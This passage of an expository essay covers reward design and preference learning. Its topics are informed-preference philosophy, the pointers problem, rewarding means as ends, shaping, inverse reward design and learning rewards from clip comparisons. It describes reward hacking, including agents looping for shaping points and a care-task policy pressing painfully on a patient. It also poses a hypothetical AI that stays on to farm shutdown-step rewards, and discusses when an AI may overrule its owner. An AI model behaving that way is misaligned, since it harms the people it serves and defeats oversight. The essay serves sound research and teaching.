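$q$ has to be realistic, and it should already take into account the owner's disagreement, because that disagreement is evidence. Suppose an AI is 99% confident in cases where it is right only 80% of the time. Each time it overrules a fearful owner, it expects to gain nearly 4 points but on average loses about 3.

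Some consequences can't be predicted from anyone's model of the environment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an AI that helps a drug company to optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same capability becomes dangerous. Judged by its results, the AI's help was a mistake, but no AI could have avoided it by following the best model available at the time. We can fairly judge an AI that aims at practical value by whether it used the available evidence well.

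### What the person would want if they knew more

Philosophers have long used informed endorsement as an account of what is good for a person. Harsanyi distinguished between a person's *manifest preferences* and *true preferences*. Manifest preferences are those shown in the person's behaviour, and they may rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi also held a principle of "preference autonomy", which makes a person's own wants the ultimate test of what is good for them. An AI that follows true preferences may therefore refuse a person's request, but only on the basis of that person's own wants.

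Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) similarly counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) built on Brandt's work by introducing A+, a version of a person A with complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their environment. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want in A's actual position, which may differ from what A+ wants for itself. For instance, someone planning to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, while their fully informed self already knows.

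Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Milk would make the dehydration worse, and clear fluids would help quickly. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Correcting Ron's and Lonnie's forecasts is enough, because Ron still wants to recover and Lonnie still wants to feel better. Their cases therefore don't show that an AI should aim for informed endorsement rather than practical value. The two targets diverge when learning changes someone's terminal goals. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool and comes to find it interesting for its own sake. An AI that served only the student's original goals might do all the mathematics for them, and the interest would never develop. The same applies to the future walker, because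 an AI that keeps choosing the short route will always be right by the walker's current scores.

But it isn't clear why a pleasure the walker has never felt should be a reason for them to wait longer for a parcel today. Connie Rosati raised this kind of objection in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. To understand every option fully, an informed adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and may then care about different things. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them wants them to. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motivations already include ideals about who they want to become, and that the theory can take these into account. That reply covers a walker who would like to enjoy walks, but not one who is indifferent to the idea.

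Full information may also fail to give a single verdict. Rosati considers a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Appreciating each life takes a particular kind of person, and an adviser who could appreciate both might have no personality left with which to prefer one. Sobel's 1994 paper *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* raised several related problems, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise. An informed person's views would change over time, so the adviser at one time might disagree with the adviser at another. An adviser who lived through every possible life, forgetting each before starting the next, might judge them badly when all the memories returned, or go insane. An adviser used to near-perfection might also decide that the ordinary person they advise would be better off dead.

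Railton had anticipated part of this. He conceded that informing someone may disturb the wants it is supposed to reveal, and that several sets of wants might come out equally good, in which case a person's good would be plural but still meaningful. He also admitted that it is a "big if" whether the order in which someone learns the facts affects where they end up. The LessWrong essay adds that an AI needs only a good enough estimate, so it can tolerate more vagueness than a philosophical definition can. It suggests simulating several informed versions of a person and letting them vote and trade. This would avoid most of Sobel's objections, though probably not the last.

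These objections matter much less for a robot choosing a route. They concern full information about every life a person could lead, which is far more than telling an owner that the ground is stable. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories that limit the information to what a person is capable of knowing, and a designer can limit it further to facts that bear on the choice. Even then, as Harsanyi acknowledges, nobody can observe informed preferences directly, so an AI could defend almost any action as what the person "would have wanted". The safest check is to inform the person and see what they say.

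### Valuing things that may not exist

Practical value and informed endorsement both require taking what a person cares about and locating it in the real world. This is harder than the formulas for perceived and practical value suggest, because they assume that the person and the AI describe the world with the same states and disagree only about which state follows which.

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why this assumption can fail. People mostly care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. In statistical terms, these inferred parts of a person's model of the world are *latent variables*. People want the things themselves, not just the belief that they have them, but some of those things exist only in the model. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

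Suppose an owner keeps the robot away from the edge because a ghost lives in the hole and ought to be left in peace. To score a possible future, the AI has to translate the states $s$ in its own model into the states the owner cares about, using some function $\phi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(\phi(s_t), a_t)\Big]$$

$\phi$ is easy to find for a hole or a patch of ice, but when the owner values a peaceful ghost, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to it. The AI can use the owner's model, which includes the ghost but predicts badly, or its own, which predicts well but leaves the owner's values undefined. The pointers problem is to work out which real things, if any, the parts of a person's model refer to.

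Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but can't penalise killings that the pictures don't show, so the AI learns that they want such killings kept quiet. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would require them to foresee the consequences, which people with false beliefs do badly. Some actions may not fit into their picture of the world at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

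Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. It seems less serious for everyday tasks. The essay notes that even an alien could recognise trees as a recurring pattern, because examining one tree tells you about others, and the same is true of holes. When nothing real corresponds to the person's idea, practical value is undefined, but other targets still give an answer. An AI that maximises perceived value leaves the hole alone. One that aims for informed endorsement has to work out what the owner would want if they stopped believing in ghosts. They might take the shortcut or might still treat the hole as a place that deserves respect, and no fact about the ground can settle which.

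### Costs, reversibility and consultation

When mistakes would do little harm, following the instruction is usually enough. Harsanyi makes a similar point about a habitual coffee drinker who might prefer another morning drink. Finding out would hardly improve their life, and the habit saves them from having to decide every day. Careful investigation is worth the effort for important choices.

Mistakes that people can undo also deserve less caution, partly because we can learn from them. If the robot could climb out of the hole, a few trips along the edge would show who was right. When a mistake is permanent, the AI should look for a plan that is acceptable whichever party is right. The long route is worth 2 under both sets of beliefs, so it is a sensible default when the robot has to act at once and nobody can check the ground.

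Checking first is often better still. Suppose the fearful owner asks for the long route and the AI is 70% sure that the ground is stable. The short route has an expected value of $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times (-29.3) = -4.6$, compared with 2 for the long route, so the AI shouldn't overrule the owner. But if it can probe the edge with a pole and find out for certain, it can take the short route when the ground is stable and the long one when it isn't, for an expected value of $0.7 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 2 = 4.8$. The test is worth up to 2.8 points, or nearly three steps of delay.

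An owner who is wrong about the ground can't tell the AI whether it is slippery, but asking them is still useful because they can say what they want once they have seen the evidence. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) asks whether an AI should help someone to smoke if they smoke only because they falsely believe it is almost harmless, and leaves the question open. An AI that can talk to the smoker may not need to answer it. If the smoker learns the risks and quits, their instruction then agrees with their practical value and their informed endorsement. If they understand the risks and still want to smoke, all four targets favour letting them.

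Consultation has limits. Gabriel points out that an AI working at superhuman speed may have to act without immediate direction, so the designer must choose a default in advance. An AI that explains the facts can also influence what people want, so it should describe how the environment works without arguing for a particular course of action.

If the fearful owner sees the evidence and still asks for the long route, the AI should take it. The owner may care about something the scores leave out or know something about the ground that the AI doesn't, and the long route lowers their score by at most 4 points. A confident owner who insists on crossing the ice is a harder case, because the likely loss is much larger. If only their own robot is at risk, they can reasonably accept that loss. If the robot might fall on someone, the owner's wishes aren't enough to justify crossing under any of the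 four targets. As Gabriel notes, a rational and fully informed person can still want things that harm others, so the designer has to set limits on what the AI will do for anyone.

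## Writing the reward by hand: ends, means and trade-offs

The fearful owner's false belief did no harm when the owner scored only what they wanted for its own sake and the robot modelled the ground correctly. But people seldom write rewards this way. They also reward things they think lead to success, and they often set the size of a penalty by imagining how the AI will respond to it. Both habits put beliefs about the environment into the reward function, and the AI then treats those beliefs as part of what people want.

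### Rewarding a means

Designers have a good reason to reward means: points for progress can help a robot learn faster. If it earns points only at a distant goal, it may wander for a long time before it earns any. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

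Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduce the problem to a row of states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forward then nets 2 and a step back −1, so an agent can gain 1 point per round trip forever, while it can collect the goal reward only once.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define this mistake exactly and show how little of it can ruin the result. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run. Let $r(s)$ be the reward that expresses what the person wants. The *value* $V_*(s)$ is the expected total, from state $s$ onwards under the best policy, of each step's reward minus the long-run average. A written reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if

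$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some number $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ are there because rescaling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. When it is close to 0, the written reward is almost the true one, and when it is 1, the designer has rewarded each state purely for its prospects.

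Their example has three states, which are easier to picture as the work of a courier robot. At the depot, the robot receives a reward of 0 per step, and each step it looks for a parcel, it finds one with probability $\epsilon$. While carrying a parcel, it receives $-1$ per step. It can keep carrying the parcel indefinitely or deliver it, which earns $M$ and sends the robot back to the depot.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/50$, a robot that delivers every parcel spends an average of 50 steps at the depot per parcel, plus one step carrying it and one delivering it. It earns $20 - 1 = 19$ points every 52 steps on average, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best any policy can do.

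Suppose the designer thinks carrying a parcel is a good sign, and writes a reward of 1 for it instead of −1. Delivering every parcel then earns $(20 + 1)/52 \approx 0.40$ per step under the written reward, but picking up one parcel and holding it for ever earns 1 per step. The robot therefore never delivers anything, and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result.

Such a small change is enough because the two policies collect the carrying reward at very different rates. Adding 2 points for carrying gives 2 extra points per step to a robot that always carries, but only about 0.04 per step to one that carries for one step in 52. Any written reward for carrying above about 0.39 makes holding the parcel look best. A reward of 1 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 10%, but a $\beta$ of about 7% would be enough to make holding look best.

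The theorem generalises this within the three-state example. For any minimum degree of conflation $\beta$ above zero, every policy that maximises the written reward earns a true reward of −1 per step if $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this for $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, which for a $\beta$ of 10% means an $M$ above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the courier example already goes wrong at an $M$ of 20.

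We can also picture this geometrically. A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state. The three shares add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle whose corners represent always being at the depot, always carrying and always delivering. No policy can deliver on more than one step in 52, so the achievable points form a thin sliver along the side between the depot and carrying corners. The best policy is a low peak near the depot end. A reward function is a direction, and the policy that maximises it is the achievable point farthest in that direction. The true reward points almost straight up, towards delivery, but the sliver is so flat that tilting the reward slightly towards carrying makes the carrying corner the farthest point.

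The designer's mistake in this example is to reward the prospect of a delivery as well as the delivery itself. A designer could make this mistake without holding any false belief. $V_*$ is the correct value, and a robot with a parcel really is about 18 points better off than one at the depot.

A designer with a false belief about the environment may also reward or penalise an action for an outcome it doesn't lead to. An owner who thinks the edge tile carries a one-in-three risk of a fall might replace the penalty for falling with a fixed penalty of 35 points for stepping on the edge. On slippery ground, that is about right on average. On stable ground, it gives the short route a score of $6 - 35 = -29$, so even a robot with a perfect model of the ground takes the long route.

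The theorem covers only this three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real settings. They expect similar problems where the AI can't often reach the states people want most but can easily stay in states that are promising but unpleasant. In one of their hypothetical cases, a person wants an AI to shut down and rewards it for steps toward shutdown. The AI may then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. Where a task ends soon, or the AI can't collect the reward for a means more than once, conflating means with ends a little should do much less damage.

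### Setting weights by believed trade-offs

Even when a reward includes only ends, its weights can still depend on a false belief. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and its owner wants it to stay dry. The owner would accept up to 10 extra steps to keep it dry, but has never put a number on this. They believe going round a puddle takes 1 extra step, so they set a penalty of 2 for getting wet, which is enough to make the robot take a 1-step detour.

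If the detour really takes 6 extra steps, the robot walks through the puddle, because the penalty of 2 is smaller than the 6 points it would lose by taking the detour. The owner would have preferred the detour, so they lose $10 - 6 = 4$ points.

A more cautious owner might write a penalty of 1,000, which works for both detours. But the robot will then walk up to 999 extra steps to stay dry. It will also take up to nine extra steps to avoid a 1% chance of a splash, even though the owner would give up only a tenth of a step.

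| Extra steps for the detour | Penalty of 2 | Penalty of 10 (the true cost) | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |
| 6 | Walks through, losing 4 | Goes round | Goes round |
| 500 | Walks through | Walks through | Goes round, losing 490 |

All three penalties produce the same behaviour in the world the owner imagines, so the owner can't find out which one is right by thinking harder about that world or by testing the robot in a simulator with the same short detour.

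### How people and language models write rewards

Both mistakes are common among people with training. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, 17 of them PhD students, to design a reward for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The AI moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the aim is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so drinking is only a means to eating. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

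A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, and 53% submitted a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, much as the courier holds on to its parcel.

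Other rewards failed only when the distances changed. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards worked, but only 47% worked when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food is close, the extra half point is worth the walk, but if it is far away, the AI earns more by staying at the water. The same participant said during the session that a positive reward for being only hungry was "not the way to go".

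Booth and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to people ranking how good each state is without considering how rewards add up over time. In their study, 83% of participants ranked states this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation. Participants knew the rules of the game, so they must have misjudged how the AI would use their numbers. The study is therefore good evidence that people reward means to an end, but it covers only one game and doesn't show how often false beliefs about an environment are the cause.

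Trial and error didn't reliably correct the mistakes. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate survey, 92% of 24 experts said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

Language models can now take over this process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward as computer code, trains a policy on it and uses the results to revise the code. The model often gets the environment's source code, so it relies less on guesses about the dynamics than a person does. The rewards it writes can still produce strange behaviour. Of 67 policies for a simulated humanoid, 9 scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two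 hand-written scripts, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was itself at fault.

There were only two raters, both study authors, and an odd gait may be harmless. A result from a simulated care task is more worrying. A policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The policy did badly on a separate measure of the patient's preferences, which the score had left out. A reward designer, human or not, could know the physics perfectly and still not know that gentleness is one of the ends.

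### Finding the ends and their weights

The obvious remedy is to reward only ends. This is easy in chess. As Van Roy explains, a designer can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including protecting the queen, even though players care about it. In most tasks, the designer first has to work out what the ends are.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing the objectives and asking why each matters until only fundamental ones remain. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time, and "avoid tolls" is a way to save money. A car that loses points for traffic may take an empty road that is much slower. If it loses points for each minute of travel instead, it can use its own map to decide whether the traffic is worth avoiding.

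To set the weights, Shi and Knox ask people to choose between invented outcomes. The robot's owner might be asked whether they would prefer the robot to arrive wet and on time, or dry and 500 steps late. If the longest delay the owner would accept to keep the robot dry is between 0 and 1,000 steps, ten questions that each halve the range will find it to within a step. The owner never has to estimate how long the detour is, so a false belief about its length can't affect the weight. With several weights, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of weights.

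The method relies on consistent answers. An owner who gets the first question wrong permanently rules out the true weight. Shi and Knox present the process and its theory but no trial with users, so it isn't clear how often this would happen.

In Shi and Knox's framework, the designer's beliefs can also affect the reward when an end is hard to measure. The designer may then replace an outcome with something that causes it, if the cause is easier to measure or to observe during training. Shi and Knox assume that the designer can determine the causal relationships. A designer who is wrong about them will again reward a means, and it may not produce the intended outcome.

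A designer can also check a finished reward against the person's own ranking of results. For this, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite orders, the score without ties is

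$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. In a study that again used Hungry Thirsty, 11 practitioners picked rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they had the score than when they saw only the reward functions.

The score depends heavily on which results the person ranks. Suppose the robot's owner ranks four trips: one wet with no delay, and three dry with delays of 1, 6 and 500 steps. They prefer the 1-step delay, then the 6-step delay, then getting wet, then the 500-step delay. Penalties of 2 and 1,000 for getting wet each order five of the six pairs correctly, so both score 0.67, even though the mistake loses 4 points with the first penalty and 490 with the second. Without the 500-step trip, the penalty of 1,000 would get a perfect score. It therefore helps to include extreme trips and check how serious each disagreement is.

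### Hints that don't change the goal

Rewarding only ends can still leave the AI learning slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add hints without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising it is, and adds to each step's reward

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

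This is called potential-based shaping. Over a whole course of events, almost all of the added rewards cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The AI gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Only the starting state's potential remains, and no policy can change that, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The gains and losses cancel within each possible course of events, however likely it is, so the guarantee holds under any dynamics, including ones the designer never imagined.

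For the bicycle, Klassen gives the successive states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still nets 2, but a step back now nets −4. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points, as it would without hints. Similarly, a potential for carrying parcels would add reward when the courier picks up the parcel, subtract the same amount on delivery, and (with no discount) add nothing while the courier holds it.

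The value function makes an ideal potential, even though it is harmful as a reward. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), setting $\Phi = V$ makes the shaped value of every state zero. The AI can then choose well by looking only one step ahead.

If the designer's beliefs are wrong, the potential is only a bad hint. For example, the fearful owner could give the edge tile a potential of −35. The robot would lose 35 points on stepping onto the edge and regain them on stepping off, so the short route would still be worth 6 on stable ground.

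Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer assumes something more about the environment. When the dynamics are known, more changes are safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, but this is little help to a designer who is wrong about the dynamics.

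Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the AI's initial estimates of how good each action is. The hint therefore acts as a first guess, which experience can later correct. But if training is short, a robot that initially underrates the edge may not try it often enough to discover that it is safe.

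Good hints don't always help much either. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that a hint's usefulness depends on the AI's initial estimates and on the task's other rewards. In robotics, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that most successful projects used direct rewards for progress, without the guarantee.

The designer also has to give every final state a potential of 0. Otherwise, without discounting, a potential of 9 at the goal and 0 in the hole would add 9 points to arriving safely, and the hint would become a real reward. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the written reward, so it doesn't correct mistakes in that reward. For example, a robot with a puddle penalty of 2 will still walk through the puddle to avoid a 6-step detour.

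### Treating the written reward as evidence

An AI can also be more careful in how it interprets an imperfect reward. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the AI treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that would lead to good results in the world they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\big|\, \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

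Here $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ are the weights that express what they want, and $\tilde M$ is the world they had in mind. The term $\phi(\xi)$ lists the relevant features of a course of events $\xi$, such as the number of steps and whether the robot got wet, and $\pi$ is the behaviour that the written weights would produce in $\tilde M$. A larger $\lambda$ means a more skilful designer. The AI uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of $w^*$ from $\tilde w$.

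In the original example, a designer has only grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later comes across lava. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the robot cannot infer from the written reward how bad lava is, and it avoids lava if it plans cautiously.

The same reasoning helps with the puddle. Suppose the robot starts out believing that getting wet is as bad for the owner as walking some number of extra steps, with any value from 0 to 20 equally likely. Suppose it also assumes that the owner makes no mistakes given their own beliefs. If the owner imagines a world where the detour takes 1 extra step, a penalty of 2 shows only that getting wet is worse for them than 1 extra step. The average of the remaining possibilities is 10.5, so the robot takes a 6-step detour but not a 500-step one. It would reach the same conclusion from a penalty of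 1,000, because that also leads to a detour in the owner's imagined world.

But the AI has to know what world the owner had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that the owner knew the detour took 6 steps, it will infer from the penalty of 2 that the owner would rather the robot walked through the puddle. It will then conclude that the true penalty for getting wet is below 6. The average of the possible penalties falls to 3, and the robot walks into the puddle. The 2017 method treats $\tilde M$ as known. That is reasonable when $\tilde M$ is the simulator in which the designer tested the reward, but not when it exists only in the designer's head.

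## Learning the reward from comparisons

A team can also learn a reward function without asking anyone for numbers. It shows people pairs of short clips of an AI at work, asks which clip they prefer, and looks for a reward function that explains their answers. People's beliefs about the environment still affect their answers, because each clip stops before the task is over and they have to imagine what would happen next.

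### Fitting a reward to choices

Each clip shows a partial trajectory, $h = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$. The learning program, or learner, gives each clip a score and assumes that people usually choose the higher one:

$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\big(\text{score}(h) - \text{score}(h')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Under the logistic choice model, people choose each of two clips half the time if the clips have the same score. If one clip leads by 1 point, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, 95% of the time.

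The learner begins with a guess at the reward function and works out how probable this guess makes each recorded choice. It then adjusts the guess to make the whole record as probable as possible, by minimising

$$-\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(\text{chosen clip over rejected clip})$$

The reward function can be a table with one number per state in a small environment, but it is usually a neural network in a large one. In both cases, the result depends on what the score is supposed to contain.

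### Three scores on the treasure grid

Marklund and Van Roy compare three scores, and their treasure example shows how the scores differ. In a simplified version, the robot starts in cell 2 of a row of seven cells, and the treasure is in cell 7. Reaching the treasure adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to cell 1. In clip B, it takes two steps right, to cell 4. A wall blocks the left side of cell 1, but the person believes that the row wraps around to cell 7.

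The *partial return* adds up the rewards within the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

Clip A scores −1 and clip B scores −2, so A ranks higher whatever the person believes about the wall. This is implausible because someone who knows about the wall would want the robot to move towards the treasure.

The *cumulative advantage* measures the quality of the decisions in the clip. It comes from Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, who use its negative and call it regret:

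$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[Q_*(s_t, a_t) - V_*(s_t)\big]$$

$V_*(s)$ is the return a perfect decision-maker can expect from state $s$, and $Q_*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ first and deciding perfectly afterwards. A best action therefore scores 0, and any other action scores below 0.

The *bootstrapped return* adds to the partial return whatever the person expects to follow the clip:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n)$$

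$V$ has no star here because it is the person's own estimate and may be wrong. Someone who believes in the wrap-around thinks that cell 1 is one step from the treasure and worth 9, while cell 4 is three steps away and worth 7. In fact, cell 1 is six steps away and worth 4.

| Belief | Score | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row wraps around | Partial return | −1 | −2 | 73% |
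| | Cumulative advantage | 0 | −3 | 95% |
| | Bootstrapped return | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| Wall is solid | Partial return | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| | Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| | Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 12% |

Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices here. Both clips start in the same cell and nothing happens by chance, so the two scores differ only by the value of the starting cell, which cancels out when the clips are compared. But a learner that assumes one score treats the value differently from a learner that assumes the other, so the two draw different conclusions from the same choices.

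A learner that assumes partial return can only use rewards to explain why the person likes cell 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people use bootstrapped return to choose between single steps from a common starting state, such a learner ends up with a reward function equal to the person's value function plus a constant. The result requires enough data and comparisons that link all the states. Cell 1 then has a high reward, and a robot that waits there collects it repeatedly, much as the courier holds on to its parcel.

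A learner that assumes cumulative advantage computes the values from its own model of the environment, as if the person had the same model. The wall is solid in that model, so the learner looks for a reward function that makes walking into it a good decision. With that reward, the robot goes to cell 1 and keeps pushing left.

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits $r$ and $V$ together, with a separate, unrestricted value for each state. It can attribute the appeal of cell 1 to $V$ and leave the reward at −1 per step and 10 for the treasure. It then discards $V$ and plans with $r$ and its own model, so the robot turns right and arrives in five steps.

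The learner can tell $r$ and $V$ apart because a reward counts at every visit, while a value counts only once, at the end. Suppose the person compares a clip in which the robot steps to cell 1 with one in which it steps there and then stays for one more turn. Both clips end in cell 1. Someone who likes cell 1 for its own sake would prefer the longer stay, but someone who likes it only as a way to the treasure would prefer the shorter one.

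### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy give general conditions under which this separation works. They distinguish two rankings. The relation $\succeq$ represents what the person ultimately wants and ranks lotteries over whole futures, meaning probability distributions over infinite trajectories. The relation $\succeq_\partial$ ranks clips, and a learner can observe only this ranking.

Their first axiom is that some reward function $r$ ranks futures as the person does. For any two lotteries $\ell$ and $\ell'$,

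$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\ell'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big) \ge 0$$

Letting $\gamma$ approach 1 means that distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

The other axiom connects clips to futures. The person has some policy $\pi$ and some dynamics $T_H$ in mind, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it:

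$$h \succeq_\partial h' \iff \mathbb{P}_{\pi, T_H}(\cdot \mid h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi, T_H}(\cdot \mid h')$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_{\pi, T_H}(\cdot \mid h)$ is the probability distribution over futures that begin with the events in $h$ and continue according to $\pi$ and $T_H$. The policy $\pi$ doesn't have to be good, and $T_H$ can differ from the true dynamics. The only technical condition is that the imagined robot's long-run share of time in each state must not depend on where it starts.

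Given both axioms, the Alignment Theorem has two parts:

1. Some pair $(r, V)$ explains the person's ranking of clips, in that they prefer whichever clip has the higher bootstrapped return.
2. In any pair $(r, V)$ that explains the ranking of clips, $r$ also ranks whole futures as the person does.

The second part makes the method usable because the learner can accept any pair that fits the choices, without identifying $T_H$.

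The proof also shows which terms the person's false beliefs affect. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step in the future that the person imagines. The value $V$ of a clip's last state is the expected sum of the relative rewards $r - \bar r$ from then on. $T_H$ affects the relative rewards only through $\bar r$, which is the same for every state and action and so can't change which policy ranks higher. All other effects of $T_H$ are contained in $V$.

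We still need to rule out a different reward function that explains the same choices equally well. Suppose two candidates both score the best state-action pair 1 and the worst 0, but one gives a third pair 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. People then compare a long clip that repeats the third pair with one that splits its time evenly between the best and the worst, where both clips end in the same state so that $V$ cancels. The second clip averages 0.5 per step under both candidates, so they predict opposite choices and can't both be right.

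This argument relies on very long clips, including some that no robot could perform, such as jumping back and forth between distant cells. Practical learners avoid this by relying on the logistic model, in which how often people choose a clip shows how strongly they prefer it. Short clips can then be enough.

The theorem determines $r$ only up to scale and an added constant. A constant is harmless in a task that never ends. In the treasure example, however, adding 2 to the reward for every step would turn −1 into +1, and the robot would avoid the treasure to keep walking. Knox and colleagues show that when all clips have the same length, learners that assume partial return can't rule out such a shift. One solution is to treat the time after a task ends as steps in a "finished" state with its own reward, and to let some clips run into that state.

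Letting the clip run on also matters for the robot that might fall into a hole. If the clip stops as the robot lands, the learner may attribute the loss of 100 points to $V$, in which case it will discard the penalty along with the false beliefs. If every trip continues into the same finished state, whether it ended in the hole or at the goal, $V$ is equal for both and the penalty has to appear in $r$.

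### Which learner suits which kind of choice

People may not choose by bootstrapped return, so Marklund and Van Roy also work out what reward each learner recovers when its assumption is wrong. They assume unlimited data and, where people judge by cumulative advantage, an AI that knows the true dynamics. The table shows whether the learned reward is guaranteed to match what the person wants.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
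|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner can handle partial return, because partial return is the case where $V$ is 0 everywhere, but the cumulative-advantage learner fails on it. For example, an environment might have a good state, where staying gives a tiny negative reward and leaving gives 0, and a bad state, where every step gives −1. On one-step clips, people who judge by visible rewards prefer the robot to leave the good state. The cumulative-advantage learner therefore treats leaving as the better decision and sends the robot to the bad state.

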